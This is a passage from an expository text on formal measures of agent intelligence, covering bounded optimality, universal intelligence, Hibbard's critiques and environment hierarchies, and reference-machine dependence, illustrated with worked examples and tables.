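*When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) finds similar reversals in a foraging task closer to Simon's. Every day, an agent has to get around barriers to reach food, and it sees only the squares next to it. Some barriers move overnight, and the agent occasionally slips to a square it didn't intend to reach, which throws off its estimate of where it is.

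The most elaborate agent remembers where it has seen barriers and food, estimates how much to trust memories of different ages, and plans a route on the resulting map. When it has no usable plan, it explores the squares it has visited least. A simpler agent has a sense like smell that tells it which moves bring it closer to the food. It follows the smell until a barrier blocks it, then wanders at random for a while before trying again. A third agent combines smell with exploring the least-visited squares. Madani and colleagues also ran an "Oracle" that always knows the whole map and its own position, to find the smallest number of steps any agent could need.

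The following results are for grids of 15 by 15 squares, with barriers on 30% of squares and a tenth of them changing each day.

| Agent | Mean steps to food | Median steps to food |
|---|---|---|
| Smell and random wandering | 200 | 37 |
| Smell and least-visited squares | 99 | 33 |
| Map and least-visited squares | 80 | 35 |
| Oracle | 15.5 | 14 |

The map agent has the best mean of the three real competitors but only the second-best median. Much of its advantage over random wandering comes from avoiding very bad days. So even in a single set of environments, how two agents rank can depend on whether a tester cares about the median day or the mean, which a few very bad days can dominate.

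The map's value also depended on the grid and on how often the agents slipped. When they never slipped, the map agent's advantage over the random agent grew with the size of the grid and the share of barriers, until the random agent needed over 30 times as many steps. As slips became more frequent, the advantage shrank, and eventually the random agent could win. A larger grid could then make matters worse for the map agent, because errors in its position accumulate over a longer walk.

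The length of the map agent's memory also had to suit the way the food moved. When the food alternated between two corners and the agents never slipped, a map agent with one day of memories took 178 steps on average, slightly worse than the roughly 160 steps of the agent that followed the smell and wandered. With two days of memories it took 28, because the food was always where it had been two days earlier. When the food moved at random among four corners, the map agent still averaged 129 steps with ten days of memories. Madani and colleagues count only steps and ignore the cost of computation. If planning took time, as it does in Tileworld, the map agent would lose some of its lead.

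Unlike Kinny and Georgeff's ratio, a comparison with the Oracle gives an estimate of how much of the added difficulty no agent could have avoided. On 30-by-30 grids where nothing changed and no agent slipped, raising the share of barriers from zero to 30% increased the map agent's average from 28 to 36.8 steps and the Oracle's from 28 to 32.3. About half of the map agent's extra steps were therefore unavoidable, and the rest came from its incomplete knowledge of the maze.

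The same runs included an agent that remembered and repeated the previous day's moves, including the detours. Its results make it hard to say which of these mazes is the most difficult.

| Share of barriers | Oracle, mean steps | Agent repeating yesterday's moves, mean steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.0 | 62.0 |
| 10% | 28.0 | 91.4 |
| 20% | 28.5 | 92.0 |
| 30% | 32.3 | 67.3 |

Raising the share of barriers from 20% to 30% lengthened the shortest route to the food but shortened the route taken by the agent that repeats its moves. The 30% maze is the hardest of the four as measured by the Oracle's steps, but it is easier for that agent than the 10% and 20% mazes.

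## Russell's bounded optimality: judging an agent against the best its hardware allows

The Oracle in the foraging runs always knew the whole map, so an agent could score lower because it made bad decisions or just because it saw less. Stuart Russell proposed a standard under which an agent isn't marked down for having limited hardware. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) compare an agent's program with the best program that could run on the same hardware in the same environments. If a harder environment lowers both programs' scores in the same proportion, the agent does as well relative to the best program as it did before.

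### Four definitions of rationality

Russell and Subramanian consider four properties that AI researchers might try to build into their systems. The tree search illustrates how they differ if each check is a step of calculation, as when a chess program examines a line of play. The limit of 1,000 checks is then a limit on the agent's processor.

**Perfect rationality** means satisfying the expectation reading at every instant, with no delay for calculation. A perfectly rational agent would find the goal at any depth, whereas the agent with 1,000 checks matches it only down to depth 9. Russell and Subramanian conclude that perfectly rational agents do not exist for non-trivial environments.

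An agent has **calculative rationality** if it eventually returns the action that would have been right when it began to think. A program that searches the whole tree is calculatively rational at every depth. At depth 15, though, it needs about 33 times the time available, and at depth 40 it needs over a billion times. Harder environments never make an agent less rational by this standard, but only because lateness doesn't count. Russell and Subramanian mention a chess program that chooses the right move but may take 10^50 times too long.

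**Metalevel rationality**, which they trace to the statistician I. J. Good, takes into account the time an agent spends thinking. The agent has to find the best combination of calculations and action, so a chess program would spend its time on the lines most worth examining. But working out which lines those are also takes time, and is often harder than the original problem, so agents can't meet this ideal in demanding environments either. Rough approximations can still be useful, such as a rule that limits how far a chess program looks ahead, or the adaptive Tileworld agent's estimate, before each move, of whether to reconsider.

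Bounded optimality applies to the program as a whole. Individual decisions may be poor, as long as no other program for the same machine would do better overall. In a harder environment, the best available program usually does worse too, so the standard falls along with the agent's score.

### The formula

Let M be a machine and L_M the set of programs it can run. Let **E** be a set of environments, each with a probability p(E). V(l, M, E) is the utility that results when machine M runs program l in environment E. The program's value over the whole set is its average, weighted by probability:

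V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) V(l, M, E)

A bounded-optimal agent runs a program with the highest such value:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all l in L_M

Such a program always exists. *Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017) explains that a finite machine can run only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must do as well as any other. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a computer with eight megabytes of memory that plays tournament chess. Its memory holds about 67 million bits, which allows roughly 2 to the power of 67 million programs. Most of them don't play legal chess, but one or more has the best expected score under tournament conditions. A program that searches every game to its end wouldn't be the best, because it would run out of time.

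Russell and Subramanian admit that they are "not yet ready to announce" the best program for chess. The computer scientist Sanmay Das, who supports bounded optimality as a goal for design, thinks the design problem is intractable in most cases. He also points out that the definition depends on the problems an agent can expect to face, and that there is no obvious criterion for choosing them.

### A mail sorter working against the clock

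Russell and Subramanian prove their results for a much simpler agent, a machine that sorts letters into bins by reading their postcodes. It has to choose a bin for each letter before the next one arrives. Its programs consist of ready-made decision procedures, each with a running time and an expected quality. One small example has three procedures, with an expected quality of 0.2 after two seconds, 0.5 after five and 0.7 after seven.

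If the time per letter is known in advance, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that can finish in time. The table shows how that program and two sorters, each limited to one procedure, perform as letters arrive faster.

| Seconds per letter | Best available quality | Five-second sorter, share of best | Seven-second sorter, share of best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.7 | 71% | 100% |
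| 6 | 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

As letters arrive faster, the best sorting quality the hardware allows falls, and sorters aren't penalized for that part of the decline. But a fixed program's share of that best quality can still rise or fall. A sorter that takes five seconds per letter becomes bounded optimal when the interval between letters shrinks from eight seconds to six, although it sorts no better than before. When the interval is four seconds, it never finishes in time.

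When letters arrive at random intervals, a sorter can do better by running a quick procedure, keeping its answer in reserve and then starting a slower one. Russell and Subramanian simulated a sorter with a choice of 40 neural networks, where slower networks were more accurate. With a letter every ten seconds on average, the best sequence of networks outperformed the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware. As arrival times became less predictable, the sequence's performance hardly changed, but its advantage over the single network grew. A sorter that runs only the best single network performs worse than its hardware allows, and a user couldn't tell this from its success rate alone.

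They also consider a sorter that learns its procedures from examples. With high probability, its value falls short of the best program's by no more than the error in the procedures plus twice the error in its estimates of their quality.

### Full marks at every depth

No program limited to 1,000 checks does better in the tree, so the agent achieves 100% of what its hardware allows at every depth, and the objection from harder environments no longer applies to it. But an agent whose processor can manage only ten checks also achieves 100% of what its hardware allows.

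| Depth of tree | Success with 10 checks | Success with 1,000 checks | Share of best, both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 9 | 0.02 | 1 | 100% |
| 12 | 0.002 | 0.24 | 100% |
| 15 | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 100% |

At depth 9, one agent always finds the goal and the other finds it about one time in 50, yet they have the same score because each agent's performance is divided by the best its hardware allows. This removes the effect of depth, but it also removes the difference between the two processors.

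Even a thermostat can be bounded optimal. If it can register only "cold" or "warm" and can only turn the heating on or off, it has four possible programs: always on, always off, on when cold, and on when warm. "On when cold" is the best of the four, so a thermostat that runs it is bounded optimal. A chess computer that beats grandmasters is almost certainly not, because its programmers are very unlikely to have found the best program it could run.

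This result is acceptable for a definition of rationality, since the thermostat makes no avoidable mistakes. But as a measure of intelligence, bounded optimality ranks the two machines in the wrong order. Russell and Subramanian offer it mainly as a goal for designers, particularly for complex environments and "reasonably powerful computing devices". That condition excludes the thermostat, but it is not part of the formula.

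The score also depends on what counts as part of the machine and what counts as part of the program. If the program includes everything a person could learn, someone who has never learned to read falls far short of the best program for a human brain. If the person's education counts as part of the machine, the same person may be close to the best. Simon faced much the same choice when he treated memory as part of the environment.

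### Programs that need only a faster machine

Very few programs are exactly the best for their machine, and a small change to the machine can change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. It applies to classes of environments whose complexity, n, can grow without limit, such as delivery routes with more and more cities.

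Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n. The program meets the standard if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n greater than n₀,

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

where kM is the same machine made k times faster, or given k times as much memory. Beyond some level of complexity, a fixed improvement in hardware must be enough for the program to match any rival on the original machine.

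The idea comes from how computer scientists compare algorithms. Suppose one program sorts a list of n items in about n log₂ n steps and another takes n² steps. With 1,000 items, the slower program needs a machine about 100 times faster to keep up. With a million items, it needs one about 50,000 times faster. No constant speedup k is enough for every list size, so the slower program fails the test. A program that takes three times n log₂ n steps passes with k = 3.

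Once the search tree has more than 1,000 leaves, any program with a fixed search order leaves some unchecked. In the worst case the goal is at one of those leaves, so every such program has a worst-case value of zero. They all therefore meet the standard, even a program that checks no leaves.

Averaging over the possible positions of the goal at each depth is more informative. A forgetful searcher picks leaves at random and may check the same one twice. With 1,000 checks, it finds the goal 62% of the time at depth 10, compared with 98% for a searcher that avoids repeats. On a machine twice as fast, the forgetful searcher beats the non-repeating searcher on the original machine at depth 11 and every greater depth. It therefore passes this version of the test with k = 2.

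Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program that passed unless k were enormous. Passing shows that a program's method is sound, but it is little evidence of how much the agent can do. The difference between 10 checks and 1,000 is a constant factor in speed, which the standard ignores by design.

The mail sorter shows what a constant-factor increase in speed can achieve. In the model, accuracy depends on running time and not on how hard a letter is to read, so Russell and Subramanian vary the deadlines rather than n. They built one program to handle every pattern of arrival. It runs the best procedures for deadlines of one, two, four and eight seconds in turn. With the three procedures above, the program does nothing at the one-second stage, runs the two-second procedure at the two- and four-second stages, and runs the seven-second procedure at the eight-second stage.

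If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first ten seconds, a bounded-optimal program on the original machine runs the two-second procedure and then the five-second one, so it has an answer of quality 0.2 after two seconds and one of quality 0.5 after seven. On a machine four times faster, the all-purpose program has its best answer, of quality 0.7, after 2.75 seconds. In simulations, the all-purpose program on the faster machine had higher throughput and accuracy than the specially designed programs on the original machine at every arrival rate tested.

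### Explaining human mistakes

Cognitive scientists apply the same standard to people in what they call resource-rational analysis. An essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, explains the motivation. People systematically depart from the classical theory, under which they should follow probability theory and maximise expected utility. Researchers often treat these departures as evidence of irrationality, even though humans remain the best examples we have of intelligent systems.

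A resource-rational analysis starts with a task and an assumption about the mind's limits, such as how much time or memory it has. The researcher works out the best way to do the task within those limits and compares it with what people actually do.

Suppose a person's accuracy after t seconds of thought is 1 − e^(−0.9t), the curve that Russell and Subramanian used for their neural networks. If each second of thought loses a tenth of the value of a correct answer, the best time to stop is after 2.4 seconds, with 89% accuracy. If the loss per second triples, the best time to stop is after 1.2 seconds, with 67% accuracy. The person now makes three times as many mistakes but is using the time just as well.

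The danger of this approach is that a researcher can often find some limit that makes a given mistake optimal. The explanation is convincing only if there is independent evidence for the limit.

Philosophers disagree about whether such limits should affect standards of rationality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* separates theories that dismiss cognitive limits as irrelevant to how people ought to reason from theories that accommodate them. The disagreement depends partly on the principle that "ought implies can", under which nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. That principle is more useful for assigning blame than for measuring ability. It would be unfair to criticise someone for failing to multiply two 50-digit numbers mentally in a second, but the person is still worse at multiplication than a calculator.

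### Do resource limits belong in the definition?

Legg and Hutter consider it either unnecessary or wrong to include resource limits in a definition of intelligence. If every agent's resources are unavoidably limited, the limits don't need to be in the definition. If they aren't, and someone one day builds a machine with vastly more computing power than seems possible now, it would be odd to treat that power as a reason to deny that the machine was intelligent.

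Comparing the agents with 10 and 1,000 checks supports Legg and Hutter's view that a measure of intelligence should not make allowances for weak hardware. But Legg and Hutter's claim that the limits are superfluous holds only if slow thinking affects the score. In Tileworld it does, because holes vanish while an agent plans. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and the environment take turns, so a program that thinks for a century before each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves immediately.

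AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, has the highest score on Legg's measure. Orseau and Ring (2012) argue in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that a real agent built to that design would compute forever and never act.

Some standards of optimality are also impossible to meet even without resource limits. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) study whether an agent can approach the best possible performance in the long run, whatever its environment. They prove that no agent can meet the strong version of this requirement. In some cases an agent can meet a weaker version, but no computer could run that agent.

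Pei Wang takes the opposite view to Legg and Hutter. He defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, which makes scarcity part of the concept. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he wants a definition to stay close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible.

Wang uses "insufficient resources" to mean more than finite resources. The system has a fixed capacity, but new problems can arrive at any time, with their own deadlines, and may be unlike any it has met before. It can't rely on a ready-made procedure for every problem, so it has to learn from experience. A system with enough knowledge and time could just follow a procedure, which Wang does not regard as intelligence.

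Wang's definition excludes the thermostat, because a thermostat never changes how it responds. But it doesn't rank the two tree searchers, since neither learns anything from one search that helps with the next. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, suggests giving task success a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how people use the word "intelligent" for animals and human experts. That would help with ranking but also bring back the question of which tasks to use and how hard they should be.

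Russell and Wang use resource limits differently. Russell's formula compares an agent only with other programs for the same machine, so an agent gets no credit for better hardware. Wang treats scarcity as a condition a system must work under. A large computer can meet that condition as well as a small one, as long as it faces problems too big for it. The complaint about making allowances for weak hardware therefore applies to bounded optimality as a measure of intelligence, but not to Wang's definition.

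Wang would have to call a machine with unlimited knowledge and resources unintelligent, even if it solved every problem. Comparing it to a perfect tic-tac-toe program would not be a very convincing defense, because most people would call a machine that could solve any problem intelligent, and common usage is one of Wang's own criteria.

### Agents computed by their environment

Orseau and Ring first combine the two approaches by giving an agent a fixed amount of time and memory for each turn, as Russell would, and judging it over all computable environments, as Legg would. But this still treats the agent's computer as outside the world, so nothing in the environment can slow it down or damage it.

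In their full proposal, the environment itself runs the agent's program and can change or destroy it. The designer chooses only the initial program, up to a maximum length. After that, the environment determines how much computation the agent gets. The value of a history is

V(history) = Σ ρ(next | history) × [γ × u(history, next) + V(history, next)]

where "next" stands for each possible next state of the agent's program and memory, and ρ is the probability that the environment produces that state. The utility of the extended history is u, and γ is the weight given to that time step. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value.

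Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent is a pattern of cells, and it earns a point for every step that one part of the pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can drift in from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial pattern is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and it may need to learn about the gliders to avoid them.

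The objection from harder environments starts by holding the agent fixed, and such a world undermines that step. Additional gliders may alter the agent's program as well as make its task harder. The best program for the agent's hardware is no longer a stable standard either, since the hardware is part of the environment and can change with it. Orseau and Ring say that the boundary between agent and environment may quickly blur or disappear once the two begin to interact.

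Their equation is much harder to use than Russell's because it requires a probability for everything the environment might do, and they acknowledge that we know far too little about our own universe to assign those probabilities. They also concede that their framework may be a step backward from Russell's for narrow AI because it makes an agent's actions harder to reason about.

They also show that when the environment contains the agent's code, no learning agent can match every other agent's long-run performance in every environment. For any agent, some environment gives it no reward at any step and gives every other agent the full reward.

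## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, and Hibbard's ladder of harder environments

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* defines an agent's intelligence as its weighted total performance across every environment that a computer could simulate. No agent can do best in all of them, but one agent can still have a higher total than another. The environments and weights are the same for every agent, so an agent's score doesn't depend on which environment it is in.

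### An agent's value in one environment

The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game where a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, a player who always guesses one head wins half the time, and a player who always guesses two wins a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice the bias after a while and may change its guess.

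To add up rewards, we must decide how much future rewards count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points a round. Another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 a round. After 100 rounds the explorer has 36 points and the first agent has about 90, but the explorer catches up at round 640 and stays ahead from then on.

Researchers usually shrink later rewards by a fixed percentage per round, but then the percentage determines which agent is better. At 5% a round, an agent has no reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, and some tasks will always need more foresight than that. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. The value of agent π in environment μ is then its expected total reward:

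V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

### The sum over all computable environments

The measure covers every environment whose behaviour a program can generate. This includes environments that involve chance, because a program can calculate the odds for a series of coin tosses even though it can't predict the results.

There are infinitely many of these environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight. They appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence, and note that intelligence tests already rely on it. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

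Legg and Hutter measure an environment's simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates environment μ on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long random string almost always has high complexity because no short program produces it.

The weight of an environment is 2^−K(μ), so each extra bit of program halves it. An environment that needs 10 bits counts 32 times as much as one that needs 15. An agent's universal intelligence is the weighted sum of its values over all computable environments:

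Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ)

The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score always lies between 0 and 1.

Summing over many environments also reduces the effect of bad luck. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. After a few rounds an intelligent player says yes every time, but in this game the questioner shoots anyone who says yes in round 13. A dim player who never spotted the pattern might say no and live. The better choice led to a worse result, as it did for the pedestrian hit by a falling cargo door. But a game that keeps paying has a shorter program than one with a special rule for round 13, so it has more weight, and the intelligent player does better on average.

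Legg and Hutter compare several simple agents to check that their measure ranks them sensibly. The weakest acts at random. A basic learner keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and usually takes that action. Another also remembers the previous round, so it can learn to alternate between two actions when that brings more reward. A still better one looks two rounds ahead.

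Legg and Hutter use a playground slide to show the value of looking ahead. Resting at the bottom in round k earns 2^−(k+4). Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down in the next round earns 2^−(k+1), over five times as much as resting for both rounds. An agent that considers just the next reward will climb only by chance.

Legg and Hutter argue that each of these agents generally scores higher than the one before. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores below even the basic learner, because chess has little weight and Deep Blue is useless at anything else. Hutter's AIXI gets the maximum score because it treats each environment's weight as the prior probability of that environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

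No program can compute K in general, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter offer universal intelligence as a definition, and suggest approximating it by running the agent in many randomly generated environments.

### What the weights do to the tree searchers

The tree search shows that success in hard environments adds little to such a sum. Since K is incomputable and many environments share a depth, we can simply give a tree of depth d the weight 2^−d. The weights of all depths from 1 upwards then add to 1.

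An agent with 1,000 checks always succeeds down to depth 9, which earns it 0.9980. At greater depths it succeeds with probability 1,000/2^d, and those depths together add only 0.0013. The table also shows the results when depths 1 to 20 have equal weight and deeper trees have none.

| Checks | Score with weight 2^−d | Score with equal weight for depths 1 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.927 | 0.21 |
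| 1,000 | 0.9993 | 0.55 |
| 2,000 | 0.9997 | 0.60 |

When depth d has weight 2^−d, an agent with 10 checks gets 93% of the maximum score, although it fails about 49 times in 50 at depth 9. Raising the number of checks from 1,000 to 2,000 doubles the chance of success at every depth of 11 or more, but adds only 0.0003 to the score.

An agent's failures on the easiest trees, however, greatly lower its score. An agent that finds the goal in every tree with three or more levels, but never in a tree with one or two, scores 0.25, which is less than the 0.33 scored by an agent that checks only one leaf in each tree.

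Both columns rank the three searchers correctly. Any other weights would too, because a searcher with more checks does at least as well at every depth. The weights affect only the gaps between the searchers' scores. But when agents do better in different environments, as the foragers did in different mazes, the weights also determine the order.

The real measure also concentrates on a few environments. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, showed in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009) that a finite number of environments determines all of an agent's score except for a remainder as small as one likes. This is because the weights have a finite total. In the tree, the first ten depths hold 99.9% of the total weight. A less intelligent agent can therefore gain a lead through lucky early moves in simple environments, and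 a more intelligent one may be unable to catch up however well it does in difficult ones.

A look-up table can exploit the same concentration. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) use a version of the measure that discounts later rewards. They show that an agent can get arbitrarily close to the maximum score by storing AIXI's moves for enough opening rounds and then repeating a single action forever. Responding to similar examples, Legg and Hutter say they don't care how an agent works inside, as long as it performs well. That is consistent with defining intelligence by success, but it means a high score is poor evidence of what the agent would do after the opening rounds.

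Hibbard also questions the measure's use of Occam's razor. When an agent looks for a program that explains its observations, shorter programs are better. In the measure, however, programs are the environments that test the agent. Longer programs tend to be harder tests, so they should arguably count for more.

Legg and Hutter had partly anticipated this. They too distinguish complexity from difficulty, and they give simpler environments more weight because they want to reward agents for applying Occam's razor. Their argument is a good account of what an agent should expect before it knows anything about its environment, but Hibbard's better explains which environments reveal differences between capable agents.

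In a longer version of his paper, Hibbard (2008) concedes that simpler environments must dominate any such sum in the long run, because the weights of infinitely many environments have to shrink towards zero if their total is finite. He avoids this by setting a lower and an upper limit on the size of the environments, so that complex ones can count as much as simple ones, or more. With the upper limit, the three searchers' scores differ much more clearly, as the right-hand column of the table shows. But an agent with about a million checks can search every tree of depth 20 and scores 1, so no better agent can score higher.

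### Why a flat average doesn't work

The "no free lunch" theorem is a reason not to give every environment of the same size equal weight, even though doing so might seem to avoid bias. David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all optimisation methods that never try the same option twice do equally well when averaged over all possible finite problems. Critics have argued that universal intelligence is therefore impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem requires equal weights, and theirs are unequal.

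Hibbard proves a version of the theorem for agents. His environments have a finite number of states and never return to a state they have left. If all environments of the same size have equal weight, every agent gets the same score, the plain average of the possible rewards.

The proof pairs up environments. Suppose the possible rewards are 0 and 1. For every environment in which a given action in a given state gives a reward of 1, there is another that is identical except that that reward is 0. The agent can't tell the two apart until it takes the action, so it is equally likely to take it in both. The environment never returns to that state, so the agent can't benefit from learning the reward. The same pairing works for every state and action, so the agent's average reward across all the environments is 0.5 whatever its policy.

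Under these weights, the past contains no information about the future, so intelligence gives an agent no advantage. Legg and Hutter's reply is correct, but the theorem still means that anyone averaging over environments must use weights that favour some kinds of regularity over others. An agent's score depends on which kinds the weights favour.

Hibbard thinks the regularities should resemble those of the physical world. He argues that the universe also never repeats an exact state, because some irreversible process is always happening. People cope, he says, by recognising situations similar to ones they have met before. He suggests writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, so that similar actions tend to have similar results.

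### The choice of reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine, since the same output can require a longer program on one computer than on another. Legg and Hutter note that this dependence is limited. One general-purpose computer can simulate another by running a translation program, so changing machines lengthens the shortest program for anything by at most the translator's length.

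A fixed number of extra bits matters little when comparing the complexity of very long strings. But complexity is an exponent in the weights, so a difference of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 10^30. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that agents' relative intelligence can change with the reference machine.

Hibbard shows how much the choice of machine can affect an agent's score. For any environment, one can build a machine that generates it from the one-bit program "1" and runs every other program only if it starts with a long string of zeros. The chosen environment then has complexity 1 and weight one half. If the string has 11 zeros, all the other environments together have a weight of at most 1/2,048, so an agent's score is half its value in the chosen environment, give or take 0.0005. If that environment is chess, Deep Blue gets close to the highest possible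 score.

Leike and Hutter find worse problems with AIXI's prior beliefs. These depend on a reference machine, so a rigged machine gives AIXI strange beliefs. They build a "dogmatic" prior around any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing. This prior gives a high probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again once it departs. An agent that never departs can't learn whether it is in that environment, because its observations are the same either way. If it is 99% sure that it is, it can expect at most about 1% of the maximum reward from departing. So it follows the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than that.

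With this prior, AIXI does almost exactly as well in any environment as the chosen policy would. If the policy is terrible, this version of AIXI scores close to the lowest possible on the ordinary measure. If the measure's weights also come from the rigged machine, the chosen policy scores almost as high as anything can, even if that policy is to do nothing.

Changing the measure alone is enough to make an ordinary AIXI do badly. The measure can give nearly all its weight to an environment where the first action AIXI would choose leads to no reward ever and any other first action leads to full reward. AIXI then scores close to 0, and an agent that starts with any other action scores close to 1.

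These results changed how AIXI's theorists described it. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) had called AIXI "completely and essentially uniquely defined". Three years later, Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of reference machine.

Pure prediction doesn't have this problem. A program that predicts the next bit of a sequence sees the true bit after each guess, so experience corrects a bad prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that changing the reference machine changes the number of errors such a program makes by at most a constant. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so if its prior keeps it from trying an action, it may never discover that the prior was wrong.

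Leike and Hutter also prove that no policy does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. Wherever two policies first act differently, some environment leads both to that point, then gives one the maximum reward forever and the other none. A different choice of weights can therefore reverse any ranking over all computable environments. The ranking of the tree searchers was fixed only because trees are a narrow family of environments.

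### How much the choice matters

Legg and Hutter propose allowing only simple reference machines. They expect switching between simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents, which can cope with many kinds of environment. They also report that the ranking of their sample agents did not depend much on which natural machine they chose.

This is a sensible reply to the most extreme examples. Nobody would choose a machine that Hibbard or Leike and Hutter built to produce absurd results, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines in their proofs unnatural. But Legg and Hutter only expect this and have not proved it, and nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine.

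Leike and Hutter discuss two attempts to choose a machine. Markus Müller imagined repeatedly moving from one machine to another, with moves more likely where the translation program is short, and looked for a stable long-run distribution over machines, but none exists. The other attempt requires short translation programs between the chosen machine and some standard one, but then somebody has to choose the standard.

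Requiring translators to be short might not exclude the rigged machines anyway. In the example with the 99% threat, the dogmatic machine can run the ordinary machine's programs with only about seven extra bits. Translating in the other direction requires a longer program, but part of the extra length depends on the complexity of the policy, and the policy in this example, doing nothing, is very simple.

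Υ is therefore best treated as a family of measures, one for each reference machine. A flexible learner plausibly scores higher than Deep Blue under every reference machine that anyone would seriously propose. But when two capable agents have different strengths, which one scores higher may well depend on the machine, and the theory gives no way to settle such a case.

### Goertzel's weights for real environments

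Ben Goertzel responds to this dependence by choosing the weights to suit the world in which an agent will work. *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) defines an agent's "pragmatic general intelligence" as its capability to achieve goals in environments, relative to given probability distributions over both. In simplified form:

score = Σ P(environment, goal) × the agent's success at that goal in that environment

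A variant also adjusts for the computing resources the agent uses, which Legg and Hutter would leave out of the definition.

In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, part of an earlier series of papers, Goertzel (2009) looked for a definition of intelligence that was neither too mathematically general nor too anthropomorphic. He holds that real intelligence is never completely general. In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Monroe argue that any intelligence with limited resources will combine general principles with structures that reflect the tasks and environments it developed for.

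Human beings fit this description. Legg and Hutter admit that much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses, and that people might not have much more universal intelligence than some learning algorithms. Hibbard argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI, because agents with built-in knowledge of the Earth do better here. He adds that Google's self-driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

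Suppose a customer needs to search trees of depth 10, 11 and 12 equally often. With Goertzel's kind of weighting, the agents with 10, 1,000 and 2,000 checks score 0.006, 0.57 and 0.82. These scores are more useful to the customer than 0.927, 0.9993 and 0.9997. For another customer, whose trees are never deeper than 3, all three agents score 1.

But the objection from harder environments applies again. If the second customer sells the 10-check agent to the first, its score drops from 1 to 0.006, although the agent has not changed. This does not contradict Goertzel's definition, which explicitly makes intelligence relative to a distribution, but it does mean that the score describes how well an agent suits a particular use. Testers could keep the score fixed by using one distribution for every agent, such as the range of problems that people meet in ordinary life, but they would have to defend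 that choice just as Legg and Hutter have to defend a reference machine.

### Climbing a ladder of opponents

Hibbard later proposed a measure without weights. In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), he objects that Legg and Hutter's sum gives more credit for easy environments than for difficult ones, and that it counts rewards from the first step, whereas we give people time to learn before judging their intelligence. His measure is the highest level an agent can reach in a series of increasingly difficult sets of environments.

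The environments are opponents in a guessing game. In each round, the agent and its opponent each choose 0 or 1 without seeing the other's current choice, and the agent wins if the choices match. The agent passes an opponent if, from some round on, it predicts every bit correctly, even if it made mistakes earlier.

Each opponent is a finite-state machine with a fixed number of internal states and a table of rules. For each state and each bit the agent sends, the table specifies which bit to output and which state to enter next. Level m contains every opponent with at most m states. An agent's intelligence is the highest level at which it passes against every opponent, or 0 if it fails at level 1.

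At level 1, an opponent has only one state, so it can respond only to the agent's previous bit. There are four such opponents. One always plays 0, one always plays 1, one copies the agent's previous bit, and one plays the opposite. The number of possible tables grows to 256 with two states, 46,656 with three, and 10 billion with five, although some tables produce the same behaviour.

Hibbard proves that for every level there is an agent that passes it. The agent keeps a list of all the opponents at that level and simulates each one. It predicts the bit that the first opponent on the list would play, and after each round it crosses out every opponent that would have played a different bit from the one it saw.

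Suppose the list is "always 0", "always 1", "copy" and "opposite", and the real opponent plays the opposite of the agent's previous bit. The game treats the agent's bit before round 1 as 0.

| Round | Agent's prediction | Opponent's bit | Candidates left after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | always 1, opposite |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | always 1, opposite |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | opposite |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | opposite |

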